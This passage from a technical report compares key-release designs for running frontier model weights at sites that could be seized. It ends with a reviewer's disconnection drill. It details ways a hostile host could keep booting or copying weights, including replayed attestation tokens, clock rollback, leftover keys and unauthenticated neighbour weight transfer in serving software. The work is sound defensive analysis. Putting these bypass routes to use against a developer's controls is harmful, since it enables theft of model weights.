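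That second arrangement is a clue. A server presumably travels with its power off, so nothing in volatile memory survives the trip. Either the replacement arrives with an encrypted copy of the model in storage, or somebody loads the model at the customer's site. If there is an encrypted copy, the key has to come from somewhere:

- If the machine's own hardware seals the key, the customer can switch the appliance off and on as often as it likes, and so can anyone who seizes it.
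- If a key service elsewhere in the building holds the key, the appliance boots for as long as that service works. Google Cloud lists a key management service among the features of its air-gapped racks, but the list doesn't connect it with Gemini's weights.
- If a technician has to bring the key, a power failure ends the service until the next visit.

Cirrascale doesn't appear to have disclosed which of these applies, and its product page doesn't cover keys or restarts. Dell describes encryption from system memory to GPU memory, which applies to a machine that is already running. A buyer who needs the service after a blackout should ask how it restarts before signing, and a developer copying the arrangement should decide this first.

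Physical theft is also more plausible than the interview suggests. For the connected version of Gemini on customers' premises, Google Cloud specifies two Intel Xeon Platinum 8592+ processors with DDR5 memory. These are fifth-generation Xeons, and the TEE.fail researchers extracted a certification key from that generation with a homemade interposer. If Cirrascale's appliance uses the same processors, its resistance to this attack would depend heavily on whether its tamper response detects such a device, and Driggers doesn't describe what triggers that response.

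### The designs side by side

The table assumes that the broker's policy is sound, that the host hasn't broken the hardware, and that approved software can't copy the weights from machine to machine.

| Design | Loaded instances after the cut | One server reboots | Whole site loses power | Host adds machines | Revocation after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseas release | Keep running | Stays down | Nothing restarts | No | Immediate for new boots |
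| Split key, foreign share at every boot | Keep running | Stays down | Nothing restarts | No | Immediate for new boots |
| Two of three brokers abroad | Keep running | Boots only if two still answer | Same | Same, if the policy allows the machine | Works once two refuse |
| On-site broker, memory only | Keep running | Boots while a broker is up | Nothing restarts, unless a broker has its own power | Yes, unless the policy names the machines | No |
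| On-site broker, secret survives restarts | Keep running | Boots | Restarts | Yes, unless the policy names the machines | No |
| Sealed to each machine | Keep running | Boots | Restarts | No | No |
| Sealed, with a boot allowance | Keep running | Boots until the allowance runs out | Restarts, at one boot per machine | No | No, but the boots run out |

The first column is the same in every row, so a developer that wants loaded instances to run for less time has to shorten that time in the inference software.

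After the first boot, the two sealed designs also do not meet NVIDIA's requirement for fresh evidence before each key release. A developer whose own security rules follow NVIDIA's would need an exception to use either one.

### Choosing a design

The choice comes down to four questions.

**1. How much is the model worth to a host that keeps it?** The developer needs to estimate separately what the host would gain from booting approved software (ability (b)) and from reading the weights (ability (c)). If a model that anyone can download does the work equally well, the developer loses little when the host has either ability, and can pick whichever design is easiest to run.

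**2. How likely is a seizure while the model still matters?** Nobody has good data on this, but a developer can work out how likely a seizure would have to be to change the decision. Let *p* be the chance of a seizure in a year, *H* the extra harm if the host can go on booting new instances, and *c* the yearly cost of the outages that local keys would prevent. Local keys are worth having if

$$c > pH$$

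In the wartime example in "What outages cost under each design", outages caused an average loss of about 3,000 server-days a year. If a server-day is worth $500, *c* is $1.5 million. With *H* at $1 billion, a seizure risk of 0.15 percent a year is enough to favor overseas release. With *H* at $50 million, the risk would have to reach 3 percent. The price of a server-day understates *c* where hospitals or emergency services rely on the model, so the operator, not the developer, should supply the figure for *c*.

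**3. What is the longest outage the users can accept, and does it include a blackout?** If users only need single servers to restart while the link is down, a site using overseas release loses about 1 percent of its capacity in a week, and spare instances cover most of that loss. If the whole site must come back within hours of a blackout with no link, the root secret or sealed keys have to survive the blackout inside the building. A boot allowance is the most restrained way to do this. A memory-only broker doesn't help in that case, though buyers can easily assume it does.

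**4. Must the site work disconnected?** Customers who ask for sovereignty may want their data to stay in the country, local staff to run the system, or the service to continue after a dispute with the supplier. Only the last of these conflicts with releasing keys from overseas. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, finds that the big American firms' sovereignty products often change how a country depends on them without ending that dependence.

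Some vendors do sell long offline operation. Google plans to bring Gemini to Google Cloud Dedicated, a cloud that local partners operate. *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026) reports that the operator can keep the cloud running for 12 months without any connection to Google and can block updates. Customers or local partners can also keep root encryption keys outside Google's infrastructure. Those keys protect the customer's data, and Google has given no launch date for Gemini there, so it's unclear who would hold the key to the weights. A developer that agreed to similar terms for its own model would have no way to refuse a boot during those 12 months.

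A yes to the fourth question rules out every design that needs a response from abroad at boot. If the first two answers made those designs necessary, no key arrangement meets both requirements, and the developer should send a less valuable model or none.

### A frontier model on a Gulf campus

Suppose a campus like the one in the UAE has 2,048 servers running a developer's best model for customers at home and abroad. The model is worth a great deal to a host, and the operator already answers to the state. With a seizure risk of even 1 percent a year and the $1.5 million figure for outages, local keys make sense only if *H* is below $150 million, which seems much too low for a frontier model.

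The users can probably accept the small loss from ordinary link failures, so the developer should release the key from abroad at every boot. Each release should require two of three brokers, located in different countries, and the developer should limit releases to a fixed list of machines and a daily cap. Backup power prevents much of the remaining loss. If half the loaded instances would still be running six months after a seizure and that is too long, the developer can make the software fetch the key more often.

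A memory-only broker would let link failures cause little disruption, but it would be a risky choice here because the host could keep it running through a seizure. This host would have generators, engineers and possibly months to prepare, and would need to keep only two small servers powered.

This leaves ministries and hospitals without a model if the power and the link fail together. The developer can give them an older model that runs on a few dozen dedicated servers, with sealed keys and a small boot allowance. The older model must have a separate weight key, and its servers must never receive the frontier model's key. This emergency service is slower and less capable than the normal one, but the frontier model's key never has to stay in the building.

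### An older model in a disconnected government facility

Governments already buy models for sites like this. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* names three Singaporean state technology agencies among the early users of Gemini on Google's on-premises platform, which has an air-gapped version. Suppose an agency wants to run a model two generations old on four servers with no outside connection.

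The answer to the fourth question mostly determines the choice here. The servers have to boot without a response from abroad, so the weight key has to be in the building. That is easier to accept because the model is an older one. If the agency or its successors kept the machines, they would have a model that the developer has already replaced.

Sealed keys with a boot allowance seem the best fit. The developer performs the first release before shipping the servers, so no host can record it, and a technician renews the allowance every six months. If each server averages two power failures and 0.7 hardware restarts between visits, an allowance of six boots runs out before the next visit about 2 percent of the time. Processors that can seal without fresh collateral are more convenient here, because otherwise somebody has to carry in Intel's data every month.

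The allowance won't get the model back quickly. A host that took over just after a visit and never lost power could, at the Llama 3 rate, keep each server going for about five years on average before using up its six boots and the instance it started with. The allowance does limit how often the host can bring *K* into memory to attack it, and it sets a rough end date if the building's power is unreliable. If the agency refuses both visits and counters, plain sealed keys are enough, and the developer should send only a model that it is prepared never to get back.

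## Finding leftover keys and testing with the link cut

Releasing the weight key *K* from overseas prevents offline boots only if the building holds no usable copy of *K* or of the decrypted weights. Copies tend to come from convenience features, such as disks that unlock automatically, backups and fast restarts. A reviewer can search for these copies, then cut the link and see what still boots.

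### Guest disks and virtual TPMs

The approved software might save *K* or the decrypted weights to the CVM's own encrypted disk. That copy is safe from the host only while the disk's key also comes from overseas. With dstack's local key provider, the disk's key is supplied locally, so the machine can reopen anything cached there without the developer. AWS's Nitro Enclaves, which dstack also supports, have no persistent storage, according to Phala, so they can't keep a disk copy.

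The reviewer should start by tracing the disk's key to its source. The production image normally has no login, so for the next check the reviewer needs a test build and a dummy weight key with known bytes. After a normal boot, the reviewer searches the disk from inside the CVM for those bytes, including their hexadecimal and base64 forms. A saved copy of the weights is easier to detect, because writing a trillion weights adds about a terabyte of disk traffic that the operator can see from outside.

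A virtual TPM can also carry secrets from one boot to the next. On Azure's AMD-based confidential machines, Microsoft binds the disk keys to the machine's virtual TPM. At boot, a key store checks the attestation result, then releases keys that decrypt the TPM's saved state. If a similar site kept that key store in the building, the host could reopen the TPM and everything sealed to it after the link was cut. To test for this, the reviewer blocks the link and boots the machine twice, once with the saved TPM state and once with a blank one. If the machine boots only with the saved state, something in that state gives access to the weights.

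### Attestation tokens that work twice

In some systems, a verifier checks a machine's evidence and issues a signed token, which a separate key store accepts in place of the evidence. A developer might keep the verifier overseas, put the key store on site and believe that every release needs a fresh check from abroad.

Tokens from Azure's attestation service last 8 hours, and customers cannot change this. Microsoft's published sample key release leaves the nonce empty, so nothing in the token ties it to a particular request. An on-site key store that worked this way could accept old tokens for up to 8 hours after the link was cut, or longer if the host set back its clock.

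A reused token, like replayed evidence, gives the host *K* only if the matching private key still exists. In Microsoft's sample, that key belongs to the machine's virtual TPM. To test this, the reviewer captures a token during an approved boot, reboots the machine and submits the same token ten minutes later. The key store should reject it. Anjuna, a confidential-computing company, says its own product rejects a replayed request because the nonce has already been used. If the key store replies, the reviewer should check whether the rebooted machine can decrypt the reply.

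The sample's policy requires a genuine SEV-SNP processor and a compliant Azure machine but doesn't specify a software measurement. A developer who copied it unchanged would release the key to any compliant machine with the right cloud identity, whatever software it ran.

### Backups, spare brokers and paused machines

A routine backup of a Trustee broker's disk or cluster may contain *K*. The default directory for secrets is `/opt/confidential-containers/kbs/repository`, according to Confidential Containers' *Attestation with Trustee*. The Docker Compose installation also writes the administrator's private key to `kbs/config/private.key`, so the search should include that file too.

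The operator may be the only party that knows how many copies there are. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* leaves high availability for Trustee and external key management to the operator, outside the supported release. The reviewer should ask for every backup job that covers a broker, the age of the oldest backup, and a list of standby replicas, including any broker that engineers set up to commission the site and never removed.

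Paused machines still hold *K* in memory but are easy to miss because they don't answer requests. The operator's virtualization software can list them if someone asks for all machines, not just the running ones.

In the overseas design, the developer can also compare the number of boots with the number of key releases. If the site reports 54 boots in a week and the broker's log shows releases for only 53 of them, one machine got the key or the weights somewhere else. This check takes almost no effort and can run all year, but it relies on the site to count boots honestly, so it can catch accidents but can't be relied on to catch a hostile host.

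### Copying weights from a running neighbor

Some serving software can copy decrypted weights from a running machine to a new one, much like the training system that Salpekar and colleagues describe. The new machine never needs *K*, so every loaded instance works as a broker.

These features exist because loading a large model from disk is slow. SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, has one called R-Fork. LMSYS's *Let Tensors Fly* (2025) describes how it works:

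1. A running instance registers the GPU memory that holds its weights with its network card.
2. The new instance sends it an HTTP request and gets back the memory addresses and the access keys for them.
3. The new instance reads the weights straight out of the other machine's GPU memory over the network, a technique called remote direct memory access (RDMA).

The running instance keeps serving users throughout, and loading time for DeepSeek-R1 falls from minutes to seconds. LMSYS describes no attestation step.

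In NVIDIA's version, ModelExpress, a new replica looks for a running peer before it tries storage, and becomes a source for others once it has loaded. For DeepSeek-V4 Pro, an 806-gibibyte model, this cuts total startup time from 8 minutes to 1 minute 44 seconds. ModelExpress matches peers by comparing the model and the settings that determine how the weights sit in memory. This prevents a machine from loading the wrong weights, but NVIDIA mentions no check on whether the new machine runs approved software.

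At that speed, one surviving instance could be used to reload a whole campus. If each loaded server supplied one new server at a time, loading 2,048 servers would take 11 rounds of doubling, or about 19 minutes. The survival times for loaded instances in the overseas design would then matter little, because the host could replace each instance that failed.

vLLM's *RFork Guide* describes the security risks most plainly. It covers a similar feature in the version of vLLM, another open-source serving program, that runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. A new instance asks a planning service for a running instance with the same *seed key*, an identifier computed from the model and its configuration. The seed key is the only credential. Requests travel over plain HTTP without authentication, and anyone who learns the seed key can read the weights from the running instance's memory. The software writes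 the full seed key to its logs, and the example planner lists every seed key to anyone who asks. A host that collected those logs could copy the weights to a machine running any software it chose, which is ability (c).

All of this is reasonable inside a company's own cluster. NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Guidelines* for Dynamo, its serving platform, assume that ModelExpress and the RDMA network are on a trusted network, but after a seizure the host runs that network.

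| Software | Setting to search for | What the new machine must show |
|---|---|---|
| SGLang | Load format `remote_instance` | Nothing beyond a compatible configuration |
| vLLM for Ascend | Load format `rfork` | The seed key |
| ModelExpress | Load format `mx`, or `mx-source` and `mx-target` in older images | A matching model and layout |

The table's SGLang setting comes from SGLang's list of load formats, and its ModelExpress settings come from NVIDIA's setup instructions. For ModelExpress, the reviewer should also search for `MODEL_EXPRESS_URL`. The cluster's management software can insert that setting into every serving container, so searching only the developer's image could miss it.

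Confidential mode may block some of these transfers. In release notes for a 580-series driver, NVIDIA says that eight-GPU Hopper servers in protected mode support direct transfers between GPUs only over NVLink, the link inside the server, and not over PCI Express, which network cards use. Direct reads from another server may therefore not work. Other transfers still might, because SGLang can also transfer weights through NCCL, the only GPU communication library this mode supports, and software can always send data through main memory.

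Signs of a neighbor copy include heavy data traffic between two servers at startup, very little disk reading, and the entry `source=transfer` in vLLM's log. If the developer disables neighbor copying in a settings file instead of leaving it out of the approved image, the measurement has to cover that file, or the host can turn copying back on.

### What NVIDIA's tests cover

NVIDIA's acceptance tests for its confidential architecture make a good baseline. *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* covers virtual machines, and its Kubernetes edition has nearly identical tests. An approved machine must receive a harmless sample key. A machine must not receive a key if its image is unapproved, its launch settings differ from the approved build, its GPU is not in confidential mode, or its collateral has expired. Attempts to log in or dump memory must fail or go through a controlled emergency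 procedure that doesn't expose the model. After a key rotation, the retired key must be unavailable. Each test lists the evidence to keep, and a separate table of failure modes shows which component should raise each error.

One test checks that the workload does not run during an outage of the key service. If the key service is overseas, this is close to testing a reboot after the international link is cut. But cutting that link doesn't interrupt an on-site broker, so a site with one could pass this test and still boot every machine after a seizure.

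In another test, the developer disables a key, and the next startup must fail so that the service doesn't run with "stale access". Overseas release passes this test. An on-site broker passes while the link is up, because the order to disable the key reaches it. A machine with a sealed key fails the test even when the link is up, because it can start without outside approval.

NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* calls the real-life version of this test "emergency disablement". Staff must record who stopped the key releases, why, what this affected and how they will approve recovery. A developer preparing for a seizure should also measure the time from the decision until every broker stops releasing keys, and agree beforehand who may turn releases back on. The same appendix tells operators to keep "rollback values" when they update a guest image. These are useful after a bad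 update, but the old measurements shouldn't stay on the approved list.

The tables leave out most of what a hostile host would try. They have no test for a cut link with a working local broker, a restart of every broker, a site-wide blackout, a machine that never held the key, an old disk image or a copy from a neighbor. They include a test for expired collateral, but none for a host that sets its clock back to make the collateral valid again.

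### The drill

The reviewer should run the drill first with a stand-in model and a dummy key, so that a mistake doesn't expose the real weights. A few production servers should then go through the reboot steps, because only machines that have held the real key can contain leftover copies of it.

1. **Record the starting state.** List every loaded instance, paused machine, broker and backup, with software measurements, collateral expiry dates and clock settings. Back up the disks of one server and one broker. Then, while the link is still up, withdraw approval for one old software image and, on machines with sealed keys, order them to delete their sealed files and raise any hardware counter. The last step of the drill needs this preparation.
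2. **Block all outside traffic.** Block everything by default, including satellite terminals and the separate network for managing servers. A list of known addresses isn't enough. In the implementation that NVIDIA built with the security company Fortanix, for instance, a CVM contacts one service for attestation and another for keys, and may contact others for the model's files. The developer should watch its own broker's log during the drill, because any request from the site means the block has a hole.
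3. **Reboot one server.** Wait until its software has stopped retrying before recording a failure.
4. **Restart one broker replica** while the others keep running.
5. **Restart all replicas.** Stop every one before starting any. Otherwise the running replicas pass the root secret to the new ones, and the test only repeats step 4. If the root secret was only in memory, the developer has to reconnect and re-enter it before the drill can continue.
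6. **Power-cycle an isolated test group.** Disconnect a few GPU servers, with a broker if the design has one, from the rest of the site. Leave the power off for ten minutes and make sure no battery keeps any of them running.
7. **Add a machine that never held the key.** Its chips and firmware should be acceptable to the policy, so that it fails only for lack of the key. Reconnect it to the site's internal network, since the test should give it a chance to copy from a neighbor.
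8. **Move the clocks past collateral expiry.** Use the latest date recorded in step 1, restart the broker and boot a server. Then set the clocks back and try again.
9. **Restore the old disk images** of the server and the broker, and try to boot both the current software and the image withdrawn in step 1.

The table gives the expected results.

| Step | Overseas release | On-site broker | Sealed keys | What an unexpected success reveals |
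|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block traffic | Loaded instances keep running | Same | Same | If a heartbeat should have stopped them, it doesn't work |
| Reboot one server | Stays down | Boots | Boots | A copy of the key or weights on site |
| Restart one broker | No broker on site | Recovers from another broker or its disk; stays locked if memory-only with handover forbidden | No broker needed | A handover that the developer meant to forbid |
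| Restart all brokers | No broker on site | Memory-only stays locked; others recover | No broker needed | A root secret on disk, a hidden replica or automatic unlocking |
| Power-cycle a group | Nothing boots | Memory-only: nothing boots; others boot | Boots | A local key that survives power loss |
| Add a new machine | Stays down | Boots, unless the policy names the machines | Stays down | A neighbor copy, or a key in shared storage |
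| Move clocks forward | Stays down | Refuses | SEV-SNP boots; TDX with an SGX key provider refuses | A verifier that ignores expiry, or newer collateral in a cache |
| Restore old disks | Stays down | Should refuse the withdrawn image, but may accept it with an old policy | Old sealed file opens, unless a counter blocks it | A withdrawal that the host can undo |

The reviewer should then unblock everything except the developer's own services and repeat the clock test, because a real host may still be able to download new collateral.

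### Finding out why a machine booted

If a server in the overseas design boots with the link cut, the reviewer can find the leftover key by repeating the boot with one change each time: disconnecting the neighboring servers, then giving the machine a blank virtual TPM, then giving it a fresh disk with only the release image, then blocking its access to every other service in the building. The change that stops the boot points to where the copy is. If none does, the key may be in the release image itself, in which case every site with that image has the same problem.

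A machine may have two copies of the key, so removing only one would not affect the result. The last boot should therefore combine all four changes before anyone concludes that the image is at fault.

### Results that mislead

A short drill can miss failures that depend on time. Microsoft's tokens last 8 hours and Intel's collateral up to 30 days, so a one-hour test can't show whether either expiry would stop the site. The clock test can catch some of these failures, but software may measure a cached item's age with a timer that runs from startup, which changing the date doesn't affect. An operator who has promised users a week of offline service should leave one test group disconnected for a full week.

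Restarting only the serving program proves almost nothing about keys, because the program doesn't need a key if the weights stay in GPU memory. SGLang can now keep them there during a restart, like the NVIDIA cluster with the crashing engines. LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026) reports that this cuts the loading time for a trillion-weight model on eight GPUs from about 495 seconds to 0.63. A reviewer who saw the service return might conclude that the site had a local key or, if they expected every restart to need the broker, that the broker had approved it. Rebooting the whole server avoids this confusion.

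A boot can also fail for reasons unrelated to the key. The server may be unable to look up an address or download a software image, or it may reject an expired certificate, and a host with a few engineers could fix any of these problems within days. The startup log should show that the machine requested *K* and didn't receive it. If the boot failed before that request, the reviewer should supply the missing service on site and try again.

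A test can miss neighbor copying in the same way. vLLM's example planner lets each running instance supply only one new machine at a time, and it doesn't match instances with a slightly different configuration. If no matching instance is free, the new machine falls back to its storage and logs `source=local`. Without *K*, it then fails to load the encrypted weights, as it would in a safe design. To rule out copying, the test needs a free running instance with the same software, model and layout as the new machine.

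Finally, the drill has to use the production key service. NVIDIA says that a validation deployment can use Fortanix's cloud service, while customers who manage their own production systems choose an arrangement with Fortanix, which also sells on-premises versions. Every boot could fail after the cut in a validation drill, as it should, but the operator could then open the site with an on-site key manager that can still release keys when the link is cut.
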